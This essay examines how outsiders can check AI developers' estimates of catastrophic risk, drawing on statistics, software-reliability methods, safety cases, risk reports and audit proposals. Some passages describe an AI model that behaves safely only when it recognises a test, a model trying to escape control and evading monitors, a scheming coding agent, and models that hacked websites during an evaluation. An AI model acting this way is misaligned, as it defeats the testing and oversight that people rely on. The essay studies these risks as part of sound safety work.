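| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable |
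| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

In the middle band, the operator must pay for a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The scheme combines the two standards that Hansson distinguished. The operator may weigh total costs against total benefits, but only below a limit that protects each individual regardless of the totals. The limit is higher for workers than for the public, partly because workers have some choice about the risk and earn a living from the work.

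Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years works out to about 1% a year, roughly 100 times the British limit for the public. The comparison shows that some of the risks AI developers discuss are far greater than those other industries are allowed to impose. It doesn't establish that any one company exceeds the limit, because Hubinger's figure is a personal guess about the whole industry and the limit was written for industrial sites.

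Anyone who sets a limit must also specify what it covers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

Recent AI laws also contain numbers, but these are thresholds for the amount of harm. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says he and his colleagues counted an AI-enabled terrorist incident as major if it killed or seriously injured over 50 people, or did over $1 billion of damage. They took these thresholds from the definitions in certain frontier AI laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of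 2025. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 set the thresholds at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

These figures define how much harm makes an incident catastrophic, but they don't limit how probable such an incident may be. California's law refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" of that much harm without giving a number for "material". The British regulator's guideline for industrial accidents, which also starts from 50 deaths, treats a yearly chance of more than 1 in 5,000 as intolerable. An AI developer that estimates the yearly chance of a 50-death incident at 1 in 100 can't tell from California's law whether that is too high.

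The definitions also put very different losses in one category. Phillips-Robins uses "catastrophic risk" only for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people, while under the California definition 51 deaths are enough. A low threshold makes sense for deciding what a company must assess, because smaller disasters may give warning of larger ones. But it would be a poor basis for setting a single acceptable probability, because a probability that society might tolerate for 51 deaths could be far too high for eight billion.

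Legislators could set legal limits on the probability of losses of different sizes, with lower limits for larger losses. Inspectors would then need a way to tell whether an AI system met these limits, without the failure records they can use for a nuclear plant.

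## Can an outsider check the probabilities?

A legal limit on the probability of catastrophe is useful only if inspectors can tell whether a system meets it. Anyone can check a weather forecaster who often gives a 30% chance of rain by counting how many of those days it rained. A developer that puts the risk from its new system at 0.1% has made one forecast about one event. Outsiders can score the developer's other forecasts, test the system or examine the reasoning behind the 0.1%, but they can rarely confirm a probability that small directly.

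### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better under both rules.

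| Forecast of catastrophe | Brier, no catastrophe | Brier, catastrophe | Logarithmic, no catastrophe | Logarithmic, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.903 | 0.051 | 3.0 |

Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. But the reward for honesty can be very small. Suppose a developer believes the risk is 1% and must pay a fine of $1 million multiplied by its Brier score. Reporting 0.1% instead raises its expected fine by only $81. With the logarithmic score, the increase is about $14,000, but this comes entirely from the larger fine after a catastrophe. If nobody would be left to collect that fine, the developer does best by reporting zero risk.

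Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so checking it takes many forecasts. If a forecaster gives 1,000 different events a 1% chance each, about ten should happen. With 100 such events, there is a 37% chance that none will happen even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so seeing none is weak evidence about whether the right figure was 1% or 0.1%. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without knowing which systems are dangerous, by giving every system the average risk for its type.

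### One launch without a catastrophe

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk that a deployment causes a catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. The developer deploys, and no catastrophe follows. The first forecaster gave this outcome a probability of 99.9% and the second gave it 99%, so the outcome favours the first by a ratio of only 1.009 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now be 50.2% confident in the first.

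If deployments are independent and carry the same risk, each further one without a catastrophe multiplies the ratio by 1.009. It would take about 330 to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the first forecaster. Running that many as a test would be reckless, because the chance of at least one catastrophe is 96% if the second forecaster is right and 28% even if the first is. A single catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring the second forecaster by ten to one, but it would come too late to prevent that catastrophe.

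Real deployments also fail both conditions. Successive AI systems often share a design, training methods and safeguards. In the extreme case, the 1% is the chance of a flaw that would make every release in a series catastrophic. The second forecaster then gives a series of any length a 99% chance of going well, so 330 successful releases are no stronger evidence for the first forecaster than one is.

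Successive systems differ, since each is usually more capable than the last. A system that can't plan a cyberattack provides little evidence about one that can. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the same difficulty with ordinary software. Engineers would like to trust a new product because similar products have worked, but nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two programs are or how much a given difference should reduce that trust.

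Even if every project were alike, a good record would support only a modest claim. If someone starts with no view about how often a development method succeeds, and it has then succeeded all n times it was tried, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it will succeed next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. Reducing that chance to 0.1% would take 998 successes in a row.

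### What failure-free testing can show

A developer can test a system far more often than it can deploy it. If a system has a probability p of failing on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Testers who see no failures can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, and they need about three million failure-free trials to support a claim that the rate is at most one in a million. One failure in those three million trials raises the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

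*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% describes the test. If the true failure rate were above the bound, the test would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean result. This doesn't mean the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

A low failure rate per use can still leave a high risk over a system's lifetime. In the worked deployment, immediate release is best only if the total risk is below about 0.2%. If the system will answer a billion requests, the chance of a catastrophic answer must be below about two in a trillion per request. Showing this takes about 1.5 trillion failure-free trials, or 1,500 times as many requests as the system will ever answer. The ratio is the same for any number of requests, because halving the number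 doubles the tolerable failure rate per request and so halves the trials needed.

### Ultra-reliable software

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Civil airliners were usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, and Littlewood and Strigini asked whether anyone could show that complex software met this requirement. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior knowledge of that rate. After t hours without a failure, the observer should give the software an even chance of running another t hours without one. To give it an even chance of running a billion hours without a failure, the observer would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

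In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would have to wait to see even one failure. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight:

| Copies under test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
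| 10,000 | 114 years |

Engineers also use reliability growth models, which project a program's future failure rate from how the rate has changed as programmers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli applied one to an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

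Bugs that cause the most frequent failures are the easiest to find, so progress slows as testing goes on. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, testing for nearly 12 times as long increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. An AI developer that finds fewer and fewer dangerous behaviours may likewise have found mainly the common ones. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers can't assume that the repaired system is at least as safe as the old one.

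Experiments found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so adding a second one helps less than it seems to. If two monitors each miss 1% of attacks, and half of each monitor's misses are attacks that defeat both, the two together miss about 0.5%. That is 50 times the 0.01% they would miss if their misses were independent.

Testing can still be useful despite these results, and what it can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt about such tests is whether the simulation is realistic and the program that checks the answers is correct. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for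 slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and testers can try ten a second, the test takes about 16 days instead of a million years.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Guidelines from Britain's nuclear regulator did not let operators assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, a rate that would take about 30,000 failure-free trials to show. If a plant needed a lower risk, it had to achieve this through separate safety mechanisms.

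When nobody can show that a system meets its safety target, a regulator can refuse permission or openly accept a less demanding target. Littlewood and Strigini think the second choice is a political decision about acceptable risk, and they object to presenting it as a technical finding. They criticised the aviation standard of the time for requiring very low failure rates but certifying software on evidence of good working practices, even though such evidence can't establish those rates.

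### Combining tests with prior belief

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. In Bayesian inference, they express this knowledge as a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and update it with the test results. But few people can honestly state a full distribution, and when a test produces no failures, the details they invent to complete it can strongly affect the answer.

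Conservative Bayesian inference asks for only as much prior belief as the assessor can defend. An assessor might be 90% confident that a system meets its engineering goal and have no further opinion. The method considers every prior distribution that fits this statement and reports the result from the least favourable one. If testing produces no failures, that distribution puts the 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the rate that the assessor hopes to rule out. Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the goal and p the claimed upper limit. After n failure-free trials, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p is at least:

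θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For a claimed limit of one in a million and a goal of one in 100 million, reaching 95% confidence requires:

| Prior confidence that the system meets its goal | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.75 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 10% | 5.2 million |

Zhao and colleagues used the method to calculate how far a self-driving car must drive before an assessor can claim it is as safe as a human driver. Human drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A conventional test requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human needs only 69 million, but one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. An outsider can use these figures to see how much of the final confidence came from the tests and how much from the assessor's prior confidence.

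The outsider can then ask what supports the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest counting how many similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of dangerous faults. A car with a simple, separately verified emergency braking system may have relevant precedents. The first AI system able to cause a global catastrophe would have none, so its developer's 90% would be another personal estimate.

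Under this method, a developer also cannot claim a failure rate below the goal, however much successful testing it does, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates. A strong prior can also greatly increase the testing needed after one failure. After a single death, the 90% prior requires 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of about four deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion miles for a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. The least favourable prior now puts the 90% on an almost perfect car. A death would be very unlikely in such a car, so it is strong evidence for the worse rate.

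Zhao and colleagues also consider what happens when the manufacturer updates the car after 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing to support the same claim. If they are 99% confident, it needs another 19 million miles, and if they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the original version needed. This is because an assessor who is 80% confident allows a 20% chance that the old car was excellent and the new one isn't, and the old car's record provides no evidence against that. An AI developer that relies on its previous model's record therefore has to justify its confidence that the new model is no more dangerous.

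*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that whether a prior is conservative depends on the observations, the justified beliefs, the statistical model and the claim. Zhao and colleagues show that a worst-case prior designed for one question can give over-optimistic answers to another. A developer that calls its assumptions conservative should therefore say which claim they are conservative for.

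### When trials don't represent real use

These calculations all assume that the trials resemble how the system will be used after release, and they usually also assume that each trial provides separate information. If testers produce three million trials by making 1,000 small variations on each of 3,000 scenarios, and all the variations of a scenario pass or fail together, they have only 3,000 separate trials. The upper bound then rises from one in a million to one in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the conservative method to tests that may be linked in this way.

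An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. If it recognises 90% of the trials and always behaves safely in those, only 300,000 of the three million provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, and the bound rises to one in 100,000. If it recognises all of them, the trials give no bound. Testers don't know the percentage, and running more trials of the same kind won't reveal it.

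### Is the number true, and is it well supported?

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes two probabilities. The aleatory probability is the actual chance that the system will fail dangerously, which people generally can't know. The epistemic probability is the one an assessor can justify from the evidence. Testing whether a developer's estimate of 0.1% is true would require comparing it with the aleatory probability, which isn't available for a rare catastrophe. An outsider auditing the support for the estimate would instead ask whether the developer's evidence and reasoning justify 0.1% rather than some other figure.

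The quality of the reasons for an estimate doesn't determine whether it is accurate. A developer that chose 0.1% because it sounded reassuring might be right, while Lord Kelvin gave careful reasons for an estimate of the Earth's age that was far too low. An auditor can also judge the quality of an assessment separately from the strength of the knowledge behind it. Wilson and colleagues point out that an assessment with sound methods but little data rests on weak knowledge, yet may be better than one with more data and hidden assumptions. An auditor could therefore approve of a developer's methods and still conclude that nobody has enough evidence to support the 0.1% figure.

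One useful check is whether related estimates fit together. Imagine that a developer reports a total risk of 0.1%, but its internal documents give the system a 10% chance of trying to escape control, a 5% chance of getting past the monitors if it tries, and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it gets past them. Multiplying these gives 0.25% for that route alone, enough to change the best option in the worked deployment from deploying to delaying. The auditor doesn't need to know the true risk to see that at least one of the developer's figures is wrong. (Figures that do fit together may all be wrong, so this check can expose a bad estimate but can't confirm a good one.)

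An auditor can also test the steps for which data exist. If testers stage 3,000 escape attempts and the monitors catch them all, the monitors probably miss fewer than one in 1,000 attempts of that kind. No similar experiment shows how likely a future system is to try to escape. If reasonable estimates for that step run from 1% to 50%, the total risk varies by a factor of 50, however precisely the developer has measured the monitors. An audit report that lists the measured and unmeasured steps separately would let readers see where this uncertainty comes from.

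Near-misses provide data about disasters that haven't happened. In precursor analysis, investigators take an incident in which some safeguards failed and estimate how likely it was to become a disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this for reactor incidents since 1979. Suppose an AI agent gets past the first of three barriers 12 times in a year, and each of the other two barriers would independently have failed 10% of the time. Each incident then had a 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe, and together they imply a risk of about 11% a year. A developer that claimed an annual risk of 0.1% would have to explain why the other two barriers were much stronger than this estimate assumes, or the incidents much less serious.

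Near-miss counts can mislead because a company that looks harder for near-misses will report more of them, even if its systems are getting safer. People can also treat a near-miss as evidence of safety. On a shuttle flight before the *Challenger* accident, hot gas burned a third of the way through a seal. According to Feynman, NASA officials took this to show a safety factor of three, although the designers had never intended the seal to burn at all.

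Developers could build a track record by forecasting things that will soon be known, such as how many serious incidents a new model will cause in its first three months or whether outside testers will get past its safeguards. If a company gives each of 200 independent problems a 10% chance, about 20 should occur. If 45 occur, the company is clearly underestimating the danger. A good record is weaker evidence, because the persuasion tournament did not settle whether people who forecast ordinary events well can also forecast extinction.

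A second team can estimate the risk without seeing the first team's answer. If the teams reach 0.1% and 3% from the same evidence, the evidence doesn't determine the number, and the developer should stop presenting 0.1% as a finding. Agreement means less if both teams used the same tests. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, notes that simple details of experimental design can greatly change the results when researchers evaluate an AI system's values. The second team should therefore design some of its own tests. The statement also calls for third-party audits to validate risk assessments independently, and describes quantitative risk assessment for AI as an important open area of research.

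The auditor can then check whether the remaining disagreement affects the decision. If the developer in the worked deployment wants to deploy at once because it estimates the risk at 0.15%, a true risk about one-third higher is enough to make delay the better choice. The auditor can change one assumption at a time to see which ones could alter the decision, and should examine those first if time is limited.

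Finally, the auditor can ask when the developer recorded its estimate. If the figure fell from 0.5% to 0.15% in the week before launch, the developer should be able to point to new evidence from that week. To keep the figure confidential, it could give a regulator a sealed copy or publish a cryptographic fingerprint that lets others verify the document later. This prevents the developer from rewriting its estimate, but it could still record several and reveal only the most convenient. A register of every estimate, including abandoned ones, would make that harder.

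### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Its main claim depends on smaller claims, which depend on evidence. The reader still has to decide how much confidence the whole argument deserves.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate this for part of an argument about cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This depended on three smaller claims: that monitors would detect every such attack within a day, that staff would update the safety case within five more days, and that they would shut the model down within one more. The calculation needed seven probabilities: three for how well the evidence supported the smaller claims, three for how far that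 evidence could be trusted, and one for whether the smaller claims together were enough to establish the main one.

Multiplying the seven illustrative probabilities, which were between 60% and 90%, gave a confidence of only about 17%, assuming the seven doubts are independent. A more cautious method subtracts the sum of the doubts from 100%, which gives a lower limit that holds even if the doubts are connected. Here the doubts added up to more than 100%, so the lower limit was zero. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3%. A full safety case is much larger, and if it had 70 such probabilities, each would have to be about 99.93%.

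Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can justify such high figures for claims about future events, but they give reasons not to take the totals literally. A more thorough safety case usually contains more claims, and under these methods every uncertain claim lowers the total, so a developer could raise its score by leaving out a difficulty. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who created the method, let assessors adjust the result by hand to credit careful detail, but this brings back the subjective judgement that the calculation was supposed to make visible. Simple multiplication also ignores the fact that two different arguments for the same claim can support each other.

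Developers can also confuse readers by giving one probability when readers need two. A developer might claim in a safety case that the risk of catastrophe is at most 0.1%, and assessors might be 95% confident in the argument for that claim. Readers need both figures to apply the argument-failure formula. Barrett and colleagues compare the second probability to the record of a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and adds that such predictions have been right 19 times out of 20. A developer has no such record if none of its safety cases has been tested by a catastrophe.

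Some methods give an argument's logic priority over its probabilities. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes qualitative reviews in which critics raise "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence. Each defeater in these reviews either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged. In the method that Barrett and colleagues used, an unanswered defeater leaves the main claim unsupported, however high the other probabilities are. This suits outside auditors because they can find a gap in an argument without estimating the risk. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company join the search, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

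Barrett and colleagues also propose a way to make the probabilities reproducible. They have language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise, in which experts give estimates, consider one another's reasons and revise their answers. An outsider can then repeat the exercise and inspect the reasoning. But a reproducible estimate can still be inaccurate, and the models may share training data and therefore make the same mistakes.

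Doubts about dangers that nobody can yet describe are the hardest to assess. In the cyberattack example, the developer relied on monitoring because it couldn't test in advance for unknown kinds of attack. If the monitoring might miss some of them, the method requires an estimate of the resulting risk, and that estimate depends on the same unknown attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that society could withstand such an attack and recover, but this doesn't help if the attack could cause extinction.

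*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a future superintelligence and an AI coding agent that schemes against its developer. It judges that people can list the coding agent's routes to harm, and plausibly block them, more easily than they can for the superintelligence. It adds that uncertainty can affect the choice of a safety case's main claim as well as the theories and evidence behind it. An auditor of the coding agent can check evidence about particular safeguards, but an auditor of the superintelligence must first ask whether anyone understands the system well enough to say what a safety case would have to prove.

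## Can an outsider check the values, and what do audits of AI developers examine?

An auditor who doubts a developer's probability of 0.1% can ask for test results, but no observation could show whether −99 is the right value for a catastrophe, because that number expresses how much the developer cares about the outcome. An auditor can still ask whether the developer has stated its values, whether its decisions fit them, and whether the people exposed to the risk share them.

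### What a decision reveals about values

Developers rarely say how bad they think a catastrophe would be, but the break-even formula turns a decision to deploy into a limit on the loss L. If the only alternative was to withhold the system, a developer that follows the expected-value rule must believe that:

(1 − p) − p × L > 0, which gives L < (1 − p)/p

The limit is tighter if the developer could also have delayed. Deploying at once is better than the year's delay in the worked deployment only if L is below 0.2/p − 1.1.

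| Probability of catastrophe | Limit on L if the developer could only withhold | Limit on L if it could also delay |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | No value of L is low enough |
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 99 | 18.9 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 198.9 |

At 25%, skipping the delay would be a mistake even if a catastrophe were no worse than withholding the system, because deploying at once would then be worth 0.75 and delaying 0.79. An auditor therefore has to know which options the developer had before inferring anything about its values.

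Decisions to withhold a system set a lower limit on L. Suppose a developer releases one system at a 1% risk, withholds another at 0.5%, and says the two would be equally beneficial. The release implies L is below 99, but the withholding implies it is above 199, so no value fits both. The developer might explain that the withheld system would have brought less than half the benefit. The auditor can then ask for evidence that the developer believed this at the time.

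Safety spending can also reveal how much a developer values avoiding a catastrophe. If it rejects a $10 million safeguard that would cut the probability of catastrophe by one in 10,000, it is treating the catastrophe as a loss of less than $100 billion. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone, that is under $12.50 a person. The developer may never have done this calculation, or may have doubted that the safeguard would work, so the figure is a reason to ask its executives about the decision but doesn't prove what they believe.

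Outsiders seldom have the information for such a calculation. The Business Times reports that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't disclose what the company spends on safety research. Anthropic had said that about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, but outsiders can't tell from that figure which safeguards the company turned down.

If the developer believes that rivals will build the system anyway, an auditor cannot infer a limit on L from its decision. In the earlier race example, a 19% risk is better than a 20% risk however bad a catastrophe would be. The auditor therefore has to examine the 19% and 20% estimates.

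An auditor could survey the people exposed to the risk, or convene a panel of them, to find out whether they share the developer's values. If the auditor reports that a deployment passes under the developer's valuation but fails under the one those people hold, readers will know that better tests alone may not end the dispute.

### Why a probability for the whole field doesn't fit one deployment

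The formula needs the probability that one deployment will cause a catastrophe. Dario Amodei's 25% is a p(doom), which doesn't provide that probability, so looking it up in the table can't show that he thinks an AI disaster would be at most three times as bad as success would be good.

Suppose the whole field has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over a decade, with 100 releases contributing equally and independently to that risk. Each release then carries a risk of about 0.105%, so a company that makes one reveals only that L is below about 949. If we used 10% as the risk of that release, the limit would be 9.

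The two limits also use different units. The 949 is a multiple of the benefit from one release. If the benefits are spread equally too, it is about 9.5 times the benefit of all 100 releases together, which is close to the other limit of 9. An outsider can therefore use a field-wide probability to infer something about the values of a person who favours the whole enterprise. But a company deciding on one release isn't choosing whether the other 99 go ahead, and it may disagree with the estimate.

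### Safety frameworks without a stated tolerance

A developer could make its values easier to check by publishing a risk tolerance, the highest probability it will accept of a given amount of harm. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked for tolerances in the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies. The frameworks are policies, published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, that describe how each company identifies and controls catastrophic risks. A company that doesn't state a tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders find it hard to scrutinise and may not notice if the company later relaxes it.

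Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition. Some compared their risk with that of competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

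In a high-scoring framework, for example, a developer might accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model helps cause 1,000 deaths. It would choose a test result that would indicate that the model may exceed this limit, state how well its safeguards must then perform, and promise to pause if they fall short. An auditor could check the test and the safeguards, but would also need the reasoning that connects them to the 1 in 10,000 limit, which is usually the weakest part.

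A low score doesn't show that a company is dangerous, because the evaluators graded what companies committed to in their documents, not whether the commitments were good or were kept. One of the evaluators, Siméon Campos, had also led the work that supplied their benchmark. Still, a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have committed to more. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, after it was scored.

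### Risk reports as records of a decision

Under the new policy, Anthropic also publishes assessments of the risks it is currently taking, including those from models it uses only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first of these, gave ratings in words:

| Danger | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and development in key fields | Very low |
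| AI helps people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| AI helps people make new kinds of these weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic then concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The benefits came from its position as a leading developer, which let it offer discounts to nonprofits, build tools for scientists, develop safety practices that others could copy, and advise governments. It gave no figures for the test. In a footnote about how it chooses which threats to study, it said it sometimes roughly estimates expected damages.

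Readers can't reproduce the conclusion from a phrase like "very low." Someone who takes it to mean one in 10,000 will think deployment passes the test for any L below 9,999, while someone who takes it to mean one in 1,000 will put the limit at 999. Anthropic may have avoided numbers because the evidence doesn't support precise ones, but it could have given a range.

Anthropic's risk ratings rose during 2026. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for its model Claude Mythos Preview, called the risk very low but higher than for previous models. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, meaning AI that acts on aims its developers would reject, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic still judged that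 its models passed the cost-benefit test. That judgment may be correct, since the benefits could have grown or the margin could already have been wide. But Anthropic hasn't told outsiders what rating would make a model fail.

The August report came closer to an expected-value calculation. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes it, Anthropic defined the risk from misalignment as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards don't prevent. It split this total into several kinds of misalignment, some known and some not yet detected, and broke each kind down in the same way:

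Expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards miss

Anthropic again used words instead of numbers for the terms. It called one undetected kind "very unlikely" and said safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm. If the harm would be 10,000 units, a reader who takes these phrases to mean 0.1% and 70% gets an expected loss of 3 units, while one who takes them to mean 1% and 50% gets 50. Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition but of little use to anyone who can't measure the terms. The formula also covers only the loss, so a decision would still need a figure for the benefit.

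Anthropic's arguments implied that the misalignment risk from the dangers it had listed was very low, but it rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain of those arguments. It made this allowance for faulty arguments without using numbers. Senior staff disagreed about the change. Anthropic had a Claude model review its assessment, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the review's description of the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company". An auditor would want to see the competing estimates, because a dispute between 0.1% and 0.2% might not affect a release, but one between 0.1% and 5% would.

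No developer appears to have published a full expected-value calculation for a release, one that assigns a probability and a value to each outcome of deploying, delaying and withholding. Anthropic's reports contain the outline of one, and outsiders can find far more to criticise in them than in a framework.

### What outside reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the February report on automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's "very low" rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its original review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if the other 15 people were a random sample and all answered "no", up to 18% of the staff could have disagreed with them, at the 95% confidence level. METR also objected that AI could speed up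 research dangerously well before fully automating it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It therefore judged separately whether the rating was right and whether Anthropic had supported it. But METR published its review in May, about three months after the report, when the model was already in use.

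METR has also examined material that Anthropic does not publish. For a pilot in 2025, METR (2025) interviewed key employees and received internal documents, written answers and a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted text of a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users, and assessed both the argument and the redactions. Readers of the public version could therefore learn whether the missing passages mattered without seeing them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended this approach to AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

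Critics without special access can test a developer's claims against its public record. Part of Anthropic's case in August was that its monitoring would probably catch a misbehaving model. Mowshowitz replied that models in one evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. He added that Anthropic noticed only when it searched its records after similar events at OpenAI. The lapse doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, which was mainly about models used inside the company, but it is a good reason to have less confidence in the monitoring.

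### Four levels of assurance

These reviews covered selected claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed examining whole companies instead, including their computing hardware, internal models and decision-making. An accurate audit of a public product can still mislead if the company runs a more dangerous system internally. Anthropic's "Model 2", for instance, appeared more powerful than its best released models, and Axios reported that the company didn't plan to release it. An audit can also go out of date within days if the developer gives a model a new tool or loosens a filter.

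The proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The model's outputs and selected documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
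| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, decision records, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, records and staff | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

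The level indicates how much readers can trust the audit's conclusion, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and say the most advanced ones should soon move to AAL-2. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't yet feasible, and they counted METR's 2025 review among the first audits at AAL-1.

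Even an audit at the highest level might not examine the developer's values. Auditors would check the company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. If none of these sets a limit on the probability of catastrophe, a company that carefully follows a lax policy can do well in the audit. An AAL-2 audit would at least give the auditor access to the records of release decisions, which would show how executives had weighed the risk if they wrote it down.

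Some of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits. That is a reason to check the case for more auditing, but these contributors also know best what current reviews miss.

### Access, independence and pay

In September 2026 Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Anthropic carried out its promise on 15 October, when it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says the arrangement followed concerns that AI companies could influence reviews by restricting publication and controlling what evaluators see.

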